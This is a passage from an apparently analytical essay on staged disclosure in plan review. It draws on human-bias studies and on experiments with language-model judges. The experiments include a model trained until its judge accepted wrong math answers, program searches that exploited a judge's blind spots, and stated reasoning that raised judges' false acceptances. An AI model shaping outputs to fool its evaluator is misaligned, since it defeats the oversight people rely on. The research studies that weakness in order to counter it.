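| Release | Material | Change | Reason |
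|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Power to the old server room goes off at 6 p.m. on Sunday; the facilities department confirms this | Serious harm: 15 to 24 percent | New verified fact. Technicians could no longer restart the old servers in an emergency. |
| Facts | Rehearsal log: complete run in 3 hours 50 minutes; the hospital's server records show no other attempt | Success: 60 to 75 percent. Serious harm: 24 to 15 percent | New verified fact, with the effect on success that the first assessment predicted |
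| Arguments | Two live databases would risk double bookings | None | Checked and failed: a read-only copy takes no bookings |
| Arguments | "There is no point in planning a way back" | None | Checked and failed: another machine could hold a copy |
| Arguments | Forecast: under four hours | None | Adds nothing to the rehearsal log |
| Confidence | 98 percent chance of success | None | Assurance |
| Earlier review | "Approved" | None | Authority, with no reasons given |

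The power cut changes one entry and counts against the plan. The evaluator first put the chance of failure at 40 percent and the chance of serious harm at 15 percent. Without the old servers as a last resort, the evaluator expects 60 percent of failures to cause serious harm, which raises the overall chance of serious harm to 24 percent. The rehearsal then lowers the chance of failure to 25 percent, which brings the chance of serious harm back to 15 percent.

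The final report shows both assessments:

| Entry | First assessment | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, from 0 to 5 | 2 | 2: not approved as written |
| Probability of success | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| Probability of serious harm | 15 percent | 15 percent, after two changes |
| Score for time | 1 | 1 |
| Score for recovery from failure | 0 | 0 |
| Has anyone rehearsed the move? | Open | Yes, once and completely |
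| Who can repair a failed copy on Sunday? | Open | Open |
| Change that would raise the verdict to 4 | A read-only copy on another machine | A read-only copy on a machine outside the old server room |

The log has to accompany this report, because the two figures for serious harm are identical and don't show the effect of the power cut. The report should also state that a 2 means rejection. Krane and colleagues warn that an "inconclusive" forensic result can turn into "can't exclude" under a prosecutor's questioning. A proposer could similarly describe a plan that scored a 2 as one the evaluator did not rule out.

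A 75 percent chance of success is below even the 80 percent bar. The hospital can ask the proposer to add the read-only copy and submit the revised plan for a new review before Saturday.

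## What staged disclosure does for human reviewers

The evaluator in the hospital example is invented, and real people may not revise their assessments as carefully. Staged disclosure could reduce the justification's influence on their final verdict, make that verdict more accurate, or leave a clearer record of what changed it. These benefits are easy to confuse, but a study can find one without the others.

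### Gunshot deaths judged in two orders

In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022), 252 people who work on death investigations judged four deaths, each from a single gunshot wound. For each case, everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. They also saw a written account and photographs of the scene, which the researchers had prepared to suggest either suicide or homicide. Participants saw either the autopsy photographs or this context first, at random. They gave a verdict after each part and could not change the first one.

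In one case, a security guard shot a coworker and later died of a wound to the back of the head. In the suicide version, police lost sight of the guard behind a car and then heard a single shot. In the homicide version, officers shot the guard. Of the participants who first saw only the wound, 22 chose homicide and 2 chose suicide. After they read the suicide version, 3 chose homicide and 28 chose suicide.

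A reader who saw only the final verdicts might assume that the wound pointed to suicide. Across all four cases, verdicts shifted by 45.4 percent when the context came second and by 16.3 percent when it came first. These rates compare the totals for each verdict before and after, so opposite changes by different people cancel out.

Starting with the autopsy did not make the final verdicts less dependent on the context. According to the published counts, 74 percent of final verdicts (193 of 262) matched the context when participants saw it last, compared with 52 percent (141 of 272) when they saw it first. This may be because participants gave more weight to what they had just read.

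Following the context may have been reasonable, since a gunshot wound often doesn't show who fired. The experiment can't show whether it was, because the researchers had altered the context, which left no correct answer to compare with. On any given case, between 37 and 56 percent of each group also gave no final verdict.

### Experts disagree about the best order

Which material should come first is not always obvious. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024), 52 legal psychologists said how they would review a fictional case of child sexual abuse. The file held a video of the child's police interview, a transcript of it and a statement by the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript, watch the video and then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the video before reading the transcript. Those who favored the video considered it the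 most accurate evidence. Others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them.

This was a survey, so it does not show which order produces better judgments. But it suggests that two careful case managers could divide the hospital's submission differently, especially for items like the rehearsal log. The hospital should therefore set the division in advance for all migrations instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

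### Prices, summaries and risk scores

Public procurement is closer to plan review, because officials judge a proposal's quality as well as its price. Omer Dekel and Amos Schurr ran an experiment in which evaluators scored the quality of bids with or without knowing the prices. Those who knew the prices favored lower-priced bids when scoring quality. A low price is a good reason to choose a bid, but an evaluator who also lets it raise the quality score counts it twice. The experiment supports hiding the price while people score quality, but it doesn't show that they would keep those scores the same after learning the price.

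In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people in the United States rate four products sold on Amazon before and after each disclosure. Participants rated a product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI-written summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading whichever they had not yet seen. The researchers made favorable and unfavorable versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, for example changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use".

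A summary moved opinions in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Part of the drop for summaries may occur because a favorable summary cannot raise a rating that the reviews have already pushed to the top. The analysis adjusted for the previous rating, but perhaps not completely. It also measured influence rather than accuracy, since nobody established how good the products were.

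The result may differ from the gunshot experiment's because participants started with stronger evidence. Four product reviews give a reader solid grounds for an opinion, while photographs of a wound may reveal little about who fired. Dror, Wolf and colleagues also suggest that order matters less when the context is far more informative than the autopsy. An evaluator who sees only the bare steps of the hospital's plan may form a weak opinion and drop it as soon as the justification arrives. This is another reason to include the task, the constraints and the confirmed facts in stage one.

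Delaying biasing information may not reduce its effect, even when people already have good grounds for a judgment. In *Bias is persistent*, the risk-assessment experiment mentioned earlier, participants knew the scoring tool's correct result when they decided whether to put the offender's risk above, below or at that score. Some had also read details that the tool does not use, such as the offender's lack of empathy for the victim. Of those who never saw these details, 48 percent departed from the score, almost always upward. The figure was 76 percent for participants who read the details before using the tool and 72 percent for those who read them afterwards. The results were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it reduced the bias.

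In the staged group, 53 of 103 participants cited irrelevant details of the case in writing to justify a higher risk, compared with 56 of the 99 who had seen everything at the start. Their written reasons showed the influence of these details but did not remove it. The hospital's rules go further by rejecting certain reasons instead of only recording them.

*Blind to the Truth?*, a preregistered experiment with 467 participants, also found that staging did not protect judgments from bias. Participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Some read background information before scoring, some read it afterwards, and some never saw it. The information did not affect scores on the four criteria but strongly biased the overall judgment, and delaying it did not reduce the bias. For the hospital, this suggests that the overall verdict may need more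 protection than narrow entries such as the score for time. The hospital could set a rule in advance for how the entries determine the verdict.

### Answering before seeing an AI's advice

Studies of AI advice come closest to testing the full procedure, because people commit to their own answer and can then change it. Researchers can also measure accuracy when they know the right answer. For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight gave their own answers first, then clicked a button to see the AI's and could revise their own.

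When the AI reported a finding, radiologists who saw its answer at once agreed 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent of those who answered first. But their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 percent respectively. The AI alone scored 94 percent. Accuracy is an insensitive measure here because only 7 percent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93 percent.

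Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed separately the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who answered before seeing its advice were more accurate than those who didn't (66 percent versus 62 percent). When the AI was right, they were slightly less accurate (94 percent versus 96 percent). Both differences are small relative to the uncertainty in an experiment with 19 people, but they illustrate why resisting advice does not always improve accuracy.

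Let w be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, g the accuracy gained in those cases by answering first, and l the accuracy lost when the advice is right. Answering first improves overall accuracy only if w × g is greater than (1 − w) × l, which means

w > l / (g + l)

If staging gains 4 points when the advice is wrong and loses 2 when it is right, the advice would have to be wrong more than a third of the time for staging to help overall. The radiologists' AI was wrong on 6 percent of findings. A hospital that considers a wrong approval four times as harmful as a wrong rejection would count the gain four times, which would lower the threshold to 2 / (16 + 2), or about 11 percent. Staging is therefore more useful when proposers often recommend bad plans, or when approving one would be especially harmful.

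*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a similar pattern. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked to request it.

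When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, 64 percent of people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it, compared with 48 percent of those using the three other designs. In these cases, 8 percent of people with immediate suggestions found the right ingredient, compared with 27 percent with the other designs and 49 percent without the AI. Across all meals, that share was 56 percent with immediate suggestions and 57 percent with the other designs. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the 16-point drop in wrong agreement cannot be attributed to answering first alone.

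More recent evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with a sample of 373, in which three designs of this type failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy such work. A procedure that helps a hospital's most thorough evaluator may therefore not help the others.

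The table shows which benefits each study found when people saw the potentially biasing material later.

| Study | Less influence from that material? | More accurate final answers? | Record of what changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dror, Wolf and colleagues | No; verdicts followed the context more often | No correct answer available | Yes, verdicts before and after |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, for AI summaries | No correct answer available | Yes, ratings at each step |
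| *Bias is persistent* | No | Not measured | Partly; written reasons, but no earlier risk judgment |
| *Blind to the Truth?* | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Yes, slightly | No | Yes, answers before and after |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes, with three designs pooled | Only when the AI was wrong | Not reported |

The most dependable benefit of staged disclosure is a clearer record, which comes from recording judgments at each stage, whether or not the order improves them. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) make the same distinction between making bias visible and reducing it in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, when they suggest hiding a facial recognition system's confidence scores until users have recorded a decision.

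### Does withholding context do more harm than good?

Freeman and Strömmer objected that investigators of a death in custody need to know the circumstances from the start. A year later, Dror, Wolf and colleagues wrote that the aim is to have experts think about the order in which they receive information, not to withhold what they need. Otgaar and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who examines the body before reading the person's medical history.

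This only partly answers the objection, because the circumstances may tell a pathologist where to look, and an autopsy is hard to repeat. A plan is easier to re-examine. If the evaluator learns from the justification that attackers are exploiting the hospital's old servers, they can reread every step with that in mind. Seeing the justification late then mostly loses them time, as long as they do reread the plan.

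Another objection is that context can make experts more accurate, so withholding it makes them worse at their jobs. Stewart and Kukucka reply that an examiner who reaches the right answer because of irrelevant context has added nothing of their own. A court may then count the context twice, as in the criminalist paradox.

Their experiment shows how strong such context can be. They showed 149 people a perpetrator's photograph and three candidates, all presumably innocent, and randomly assigned each candidate a short biography. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51 percent chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before.

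Their reply is convincing when the examiner provides one piece of evidence and someone else makes the decision. It is weaker if the evaluator's verdict decides the matter, because the hospital then mainly needs that verdict to be right. The reply also addresses irrelevant context, whereas a justification may contain relevant facts.

Defenders of the forensic method also dispute the negative results. Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride made three criticisms of the risk-assessment experiment, and Oberlader and Verschuere replied in 2025. One criticism was that the method calls for excluding irrelevant information, not delaying it. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists assessing an offender have to analyze the whole file and have little guidance on what is relevant. Another was that real assessors do not learn the correct score from the tool. Oberlader and Verschuere agreed,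 but said they wanted all their participants, who were not experts, to start from the same score.

They largely conceded the remaining point, that the experiment could not show how judgments changed along the way. They called for studies that use experts and test the whole method, including the documentation of changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that delay alone can fail, but weaker evidence against combining staging with a sealed assessment and rules for revising it. Using experts might not change the result much, since Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

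### Lost time

In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they answered before seeing the AI's advice or saw it from the start. Times varied widely between individuals, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Those who answered first rated how much the AI sped up their work at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 in the other group. They also reported that its advice was useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the other group.

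The time figures leave out much of the work in plan review. Software could hide the AI's answers until the radiologist clicked a button, but the hospital has to extract facts, rewrite loaded wording and confirm claims with other departments. It may therefore want to use staged review only for plans that are hard to undo, such as shutting down the old servers. An evaluator who finds the procedure tedious may also only skim the justification.

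### Reviewers who cling to their first answer

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, even though they had disagreed with the AI on more than 1,200. Each finding was either present or absent, so in every disagreement either the radiologist or the AI was right. The AI's higher overall accuracy implies that it was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, so the radiologists probably kept many wrong answers. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that having to reopen a finished analysis may have led the radiologists to disregard the AI's advice.

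When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not reported, they also wanted a colleague's opinion less often if they had answered before seeing the AI's answer (6 percent of the time) than if they had seen it at once (11 percent). Judging a plan before reading its justification may similarly make a reviewer more confident than the evidence warrants.

People do not always stick to their first answer, as the gunshot verdicts show. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research finding that people often give less weight to advice that is far from their own first judgment, but that clinicians have moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. In an experiment described by Otgaar and colleagues, students acting as jurors tended to repeat their tentative verdicts. This alone does not show that they were reluctant to change their minds, because someone who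 finds the evidence convincing the first time may find it convincing again.

Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI's answer immediately and requiring radiologists who disagree with it on a critical finding to write down their reasons or get a second opinion. This might encourage people to take good advice more seriously, but reviewers would no longer give an independent first answer, and disagreeing would take more work than agreeing. With a persuasive proposer, this would make reviewers more likely to approve.

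The hospital can keep the sealed assessment but have the evaluator return to the plan after the reveal. For each confirmed fact, the case manager can ask which entries it affects and have the evaluator reread the related steps of the plan before marking any entry as kept. The second evaluator's random checks could also cover entries that stayed the same despite a relevant new fact, such as a chance of success left at 60 percent after the evaluator learned of a complete rehearsal.

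## Whether committing first makes language-model evaluators more accurate

People who answered before seeing an AI's advice were not reliably more accurate. Language models could gain more, because software can require a model to write down its own answer before continuing. Two studies from 2026 tested commit-first judging, in which a model commits to its own answer before using the answer it has to judge. Both found that the method can almost eliminate false acceptances but can do harm when the judge cannot solve the task itself. Neither study used plans or withheld a justification.

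### Wrong sums that a judge accepted

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, first produced wrong answers that a judge tended to accept. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The instructions kept the model from working through the problems, so its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent on 1,319 test problems, but the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent.

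Zhou then had the same judge assess the trained model's answers in four ways.

| What the judge did | Share of wrong answers it accepted | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the answer in front of it | 90.6 percent | 1,319 |
| Scored the answer, with instructions to solve the problem first and reject when unsure | 71.9 percent | 128 |
| Wrote "My answer: ..." first, with the other answer in view, and accepted only a match | 1.2 percent | 128 |
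| Solved the problem without seeing the other answer, and accepted only a match | 1.0 percent | 1,319 |

Roughly 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so 1.2 percent is about one answer. The rate in the last row is nearly the same and is based on more than a thousand wrong answers. A judge from another model family, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 3.5 percent of wrong answers when it committed first.

Zhou attributes the drop from 71.9 to 1.2 percent to the order of work, but the acceptance rule changed too. The committing judge's answer had to match exactly, whereas the judge told to solve the problem first gave a score. That judge's reply was also limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and apparently had to contain only scores and a short explanation, so it may never have solved the problem. In a later experiment with a different model, Zhou allowed 2,048 tokens for solving a problem but 256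 for scoring an answer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the judge solve the problem, regardless of when it does so. The hospital can therefore require its evaluator to write out calculations, such as the time needed to copy the database, instead of only telling it to think carefully.

Adding judges was a poor substitute for committing first. When Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all approved it, 65 percent of the wrong answers still got through, averaged over three training runs. The three judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. When Zhou instead based the training reward on the judge solving the problem without seeing the other answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This matters for plan review because a proposer may also have learned in training what its evaluators approve.

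### Why the judge's own accuracy limits false acceptances

Zhou derives a limit on how often a committing judge can accept a wrong answer. Let g be the correct answer to a problem, a the wrong answer under review, and S the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if S equals a. Since a is wrong, S must be wrong too whenever the judge accepts. The false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed the rate at which the judge gets these problems wrong:

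P(S = a) ≤ P(S ≠ g) = 1 − s

Here s is the judge's solving accuracy on the problems where the answer under review is wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the test problems. If it did equally well on this subset, it would accept at most 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, or 7 percent, of the wrong answers. The actual rate was lower because when two solvers are both wrong, they often get different numbers. If one in seven of the judge's errors matched the answer under review, the rate would be 1 percent.

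This limit is useful only if the judge reaches its answer independently. Seeing a wrong answer can make the judge worse at solving the problem, so its accuracy when it works alone may not apply to the review.

An evaluator's overall accuracy can also be misleading when the system under review is usually right. In the math experiment, about 80 percent of the answers were wrong, so even if all the judge's errors fell on those problems, the limit would rise only from 7 to about 9 percent. Suppose instead that a proposer is right 90 percent of the time and the evaluator solves 93 percent of the same tasks. If both tend to fail on the same tasks, all of the evaluator's errors could fall on the 10 percent that the proposer gets wrong, and the limit would be 7/10, or 70 percent. The hospital should therefore measure its evaluator's accuracy on the kinds of task that proposers get wrong.

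A judge that commits first also rejects every correct answer that it fails to reach itself. In Zhou's test without the other answer in view, the judge rejected 3 percent of correct answers, and a weaker solver would reject more.

### What a rate above the limit reveals

A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own cannot accept a larger share of wrong answers than the limit. If the limit is 7 percent and the judge accepts 71.9 percent of wrong answers, it exceeds the limit by about 65 percentage points. Either the answer under review influenced the judge's own solution, which is anchoring, or the judge did not solve the problem and compare the results.

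If the judge did follow those steps, the excess also gives a minimum for how much the answer under review influenced the judge's own answer. Zhou shows that the two answers share at least 2Δ² nats of information, where Δ is the excess. For Δ = 0.649, that is 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

The hospital could run this check on its own evaluator, using questions whose answers the hospital already knows. The evaluator first answers the questions alone, then judges a wrong answer to each one in a separate session. If it solves 90 percent alone but accepts 30 percent of the wrong answers, it exceeds the 10 percent limit by 20 points. A rate below the limit doesn't prove independence. An evaluator that solves only half the questions could accept 40 percent of the wrong answers through anchoring and still pass.

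### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Zhou also tested judges on 120 programming problems, with 16 programs for each. The judge's approval determined which program to select, and hidden tests showed whether that program worked. The smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, approved the selected programs 59 percentage points more often than they passed the tests. When it committed to its own solution before judging, the gap widened to 64 points because most of its solutions were wrong. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points.

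In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Idil Gozel examined the same weakness with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python programs at a time for a small task. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The best two programs served as the starting point for the next eight, until there were 96. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a set of hidden tests.

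One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. The search found programs that also merged ranges with a gap between them, so that 1–2 and 3–4 became 1–4. The judge gave one such program a perfect score and cited the faulty line as the reason. The visible tests couldn't expose the fault because correct and faulty programs gave the same results on all of them.

Gozel then had the judge solve each task once before any scoring, and compared the programs with that solution. The table gives the number of wrongly favored programs in each of two runs.

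| Task | Standard judge | Commit-first judge | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge number ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Correct |
| Read durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Wrong |

On the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed text. In one commit-first run, the final programs passed 67 percent of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's program, while the evaluator's average score was 0.99. In the other run, they passed 96 percent. The method gave no protection here because when the judge gets a task wrong, its solving accuracy on that task is zero, and the limit derived above is then 100 percent.

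In the hospital case, an evaluator might first write a migration plan that, like the proposer's, shuts down the old servers with no way to roll back. The evaluator would then approve the proposer's plan because the two plans matched. This is especially likely if the same language model plays both roles, because it will tend to make the same errors in both.

Gozel's study is small, with four tasks. Two were so easy for Sonnet 5 that no wrongly favored programs appeared under either method, and the other two had two runs per method. The 96 programs in a run are not independent trials, since later programs build on earlier ones. Gozel was also founding a company to assess automated evaluators, but has published the test suites and program records so others can recheck the counts. Still, the harm on the second task fits Zhou's result with the weakest judge.

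### Testing whether the judge can do the task

Because the result depends on the judge's own answer, Gozel suggests testing the judge's answers in advance. Each judge tried to solve each task three times, and the hidden tests scored the attempts. Twelve attempts cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Neither judge solved the duration task, where committing first had backfired. Haiku solved the range task three times out of three, and Opus only once. When Haiku judged the range task in the standard way, without its own answer, it wrongly favored only 4 of 96 programs, so a larger model isn't always the safer evaluator.

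Opus's result shows that three attempts establish little about how often a judge can solve a task. Opus had solved the range task only once in three attempts, yet committing first worked in both of its runs on that task. Gozel recorded the committed solution for only one of these runs, and it was correct. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, and no successes in three is compatible with a rate as high as 71 percent. Thirty attempts at each of the four tasks would have cost about £1.50 for Opus. A judge that failed all 30 attempts at a task would probably have a success rate below 12 percent.

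To use this test, a hospital needs tasks with known answers, such as past migrations. It could give the evaluator the starting conditions of each migration and ask how long the copying took, whether the disks had enough space, and which step failed. An evaluator that cannot work these out should not judge the next plan by comparing that plan with its own answers.

The hospital would also have to build commit-first judging itself. Gozel audited 27 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Three were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 had the judge commit to its own answer first and then accept only answers that matched it. Nine had the judge reason step by step with the answer already in view, much like the judge that accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. These nine prompts share a typo, which shows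 that they were copied from one original. Companies often modify such defaults, so the audit does not show what they use in practice.

### Delaying a justification instead of an answer

In plan review, the plan corresponds to the proposer's answer, and the evaluator reads it in stage one. The evaluator is then judging a plan it has already seen, just as Zhou's judge was scoring answers it had seen when it accepted most of the wrong ones. The math experiment therefore doesn't show that delaying the justification helps. If anything, it suggests that the delay is not enough and that the evaluator should also produce something of its own before reading the plan.

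Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Each model judged every answer with and without a short explanation. On average, the models rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers without an explanation and 30 percent with one. Leaving out the explanation helped the models catch more wrong answers, but they still accepted more than half of them.

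Explanations also made the models reject fewer correct answers, 13 percent instead of 23 percent, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Explanations mainly made the models more likely to accept any answer. Leaving them out raises accuracy by 12.7 points on wrong answers and lowers it by 10.7 points on correct ones. By the formula used for the radiologists, leaving them out improves overall accuracy only if more than 46 percent of the answers are wrong. If a wrong approval does four times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

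In this experiment, plain explanations increased acceptance as much as deliberately persuasive ones, while vague text that could accompany any answer did not increase it. A case manager therefore can't make a justification safe by removing its rhetoric, because specific, plausible reasons can also mislead a judge. The effect didn't hold for every model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

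Cai and colleagues also told ten of the models to work out their own answer before checking the one under review. With persuasive explanations present, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose only from 24 to 28 percent, compared with 40 percent when there was no explanation. The models had to give their verdict as a single letter, so they never wrote down their own answer. As in the math experiment, telling the judge to solve the problem first had little effect when it didn't have to commit to an answer.

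Changing only an agent's stated reasoning, and not its actions, also raised judges' false acceptances in *Gaming the Judge* (2026).

For some judges, however, reasons are useful evidence. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges either an answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that had produced it. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got only 23 percent of one set of factual questions right. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, it accepted 8 percent of the wrong answers instead of 29 percent, and its overall accuracy rose from 76 to 84 percent. But it also rejected 44 percent of the correct answers, up from 9 percent. When Qwen3-8B, a weaker judge, evaluated its own answers, it accepted 50 percent of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 86 percent with it.

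The reasoning in this study was a model's working notes, which may include doubts and guesses that a justification written for an evaluator is likely to leave out. The quality of the reasoning also mattered, since all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers when the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Even so, the gain for Sonnet is a good reason to reveal the justification in the second stage. None of these experiments had a judge commit to a verdict and then revise it after reading the explanation, so they cannot show whether a two-stage review combines the advantages of both conditions.

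### Many plans can be good

Each math problem in these tests has one right answer, but a migration can have many good plans. An evaluator that first wrote a plan to migrate over two weekends, then accepted only an exact match, would reject a safe one-night plan and nearly every other good one.

Accepting plans that are "similar enough" removes the protection that the limit provides. Under exact matching, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is also wrong. With a looser rule, an evaluator that wrote an excellent plan can still accept a bad one, such as a plan that matches nine of the evaluator's ten steps and omits only the fallback.

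Programs raise a similar problem, because two correct programs can look quite different. This may be one reason the larger judge in Zhou's programming test still had a gap of 23 points after committing first, although those problems were also harder than grade-school math.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with reference answers, which made judgments of summaries worse but raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on questions with one correct answer. An evaluator's own migration plan is more like a reference summary, because it is one of many acceptable plans.

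Writing something before judging does not always make an evaluator more accurate either. Kumar and colleagues had an evaluator restate a source document before judging a summary of it. Its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

Commit-first judging works well for the parts of a plan that have a single right answer. Before the evaluator sees the five hours in the plan or the forecast in the justification, the case manager can give it the database size and network speed and ask how long copying will take. The same method works for disk space, or for the number of hours between the end of the move and the power cut. If the evaluator's figure differs from the proposer's, someone can find out which is wrong.

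### Committed criteria instead of a committed answer

For the rest of the plan, the evaluator needs to commit something else. Zhou suggests criteria or executable tests for open-ended work, but leaves both to future research. Another possibility is an evidence lock, which freezes a model's notes on the evidence.

Criteria can produce a similar limit. Suppose the evaluator approves exactly those plans that meet every criterion on a list written in advance. If c is the share of bad plans that fail at least one criterion, and the evaluator applies the list correctly, the false acceptance rate is 1 − c. For example, if 80 of 100 bad plans fail at least one criterion, the evaluator approves the other 20. The limit therefore depends on the list's coverage instead of the judge's solving accuracy, and many different good plans can pass.

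The weak point is that the evaluator may misapply the checklist, since a criterion such as "The hospital can recover from a failed copy" still calls for judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which judges favored outputs from their own model family even under objective criteria, and marked up to half of the failing outputs as satisfactory. In another study, small changes to the wording of the criteria altered judges' verdicts on safety. These findings are further reasons to keep the checklist's wording fixed and to choose an evaluator from a different model family than the proposer.

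Specific criteria are also better than general ones. When Kumar and colleagues told an evaluator which requirements to check, it raised about 3.6 fewer false alarms per error-free answer, averaged over their other test conditions. This did not help it find more errors.

Evaluators may be more accurate when asked about outcomes than when asked whether reasons are correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this with explanations of why a system had denied a request. Three models rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations as correct or nearly so, and these ratings did little to separate useful explanations from useless ones. The models also rated whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. On that question, GPT-6 Luna's ratings put a useful explanation above a useless one 97 percent of the time and Gemma-4-31B's did so 92 percent of the time,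 but Qwen3.8-27B's did so only 67 percent of the time. Identifying the reliable models required an exact check of the outcomes.

The hospital's list should therefore include "Will booking be open by 7 a.m. on Monday?" rather than "Is the reasoning behind the plan sound?" The researchers could calculate whether a request would succeed, but the hospital would have to test its evaluator on past migrations with known results to find out whether it answers such questions well.

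### Executable tests

Tests that a program can run depend less on the evaluator's judgment, and a persuasive justification cannot change their results. Before reading the plan, the evaluator can commit to a script that compares the appointments in the old and new databases, and to a requirement that booking works in a trial run. Another test could interrupt the copy halfway and check whether the hospital can restore service.

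But a plan can pass every test and still be bad. On the range task, every program that Gozel's search produced passed all the visible tests, and the standard judge still wrongly favored more than 90 percent of them. A proposer with access to the hospital's tests can write a plan that passes them and fails elsewhere. The hospital should hide some tests from the proposer and replace them once their results are known.

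It should also check whether the tests miss faults or reject good plans. Gozel ran the hidden tests on 16 deliberately faulty programs, and they caught 15. The one they missed changed its input list, and the test for that fault used an example in which the change made no difference. Gozel also compared each of the 13 hidden checks with the task description and found two that tested for something the description didn't require. The hospital can do the same by running its tests on a few migrations with known faults and tracing every test to a stated constraint. For instance, a test that required the move to finish by Sunday morning would fail good plans if the only deadline is Monday at 7 a.m.

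A trial run can show that the copy finishes in time on test servers, but not whether a technician will be available on Sunday if the real copy fails, or whether the clinics should accept a 15 percent chance of opening on Monday without their appointment lists.

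## What a language model should carry from the first stage to the second

Unlike a human evaluator, who remembers reading the plan the day before, a language model may retain nothing from stage one when it receives the justification. The case manager therefore has to decide what information about stage one to give the model.

Deciding what the model carries into the second stage involves three choices. The case manager can continue the conversation in which the model wrote its first assessment, or start a new call with no history. The prompt can include the first assessment or leave it out. It can contain the whole plan or only the model's stage-one notes on it.

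The evidence suggests that keeping the conversation open and pasting the justification underneath the first assessment is a poor choice, even though it would be the easiest arrangement for the hospital.

### One conversation or a new call

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models over several turns. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the melting is mentioned has to change its answer to five.

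On average, the models did 39 percent worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. They often answered before they had all the facts, then relied too heavily on those early answers. Their good attempts at a task got only 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the information would help two of the models. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four tasks.

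| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Several turns, each repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
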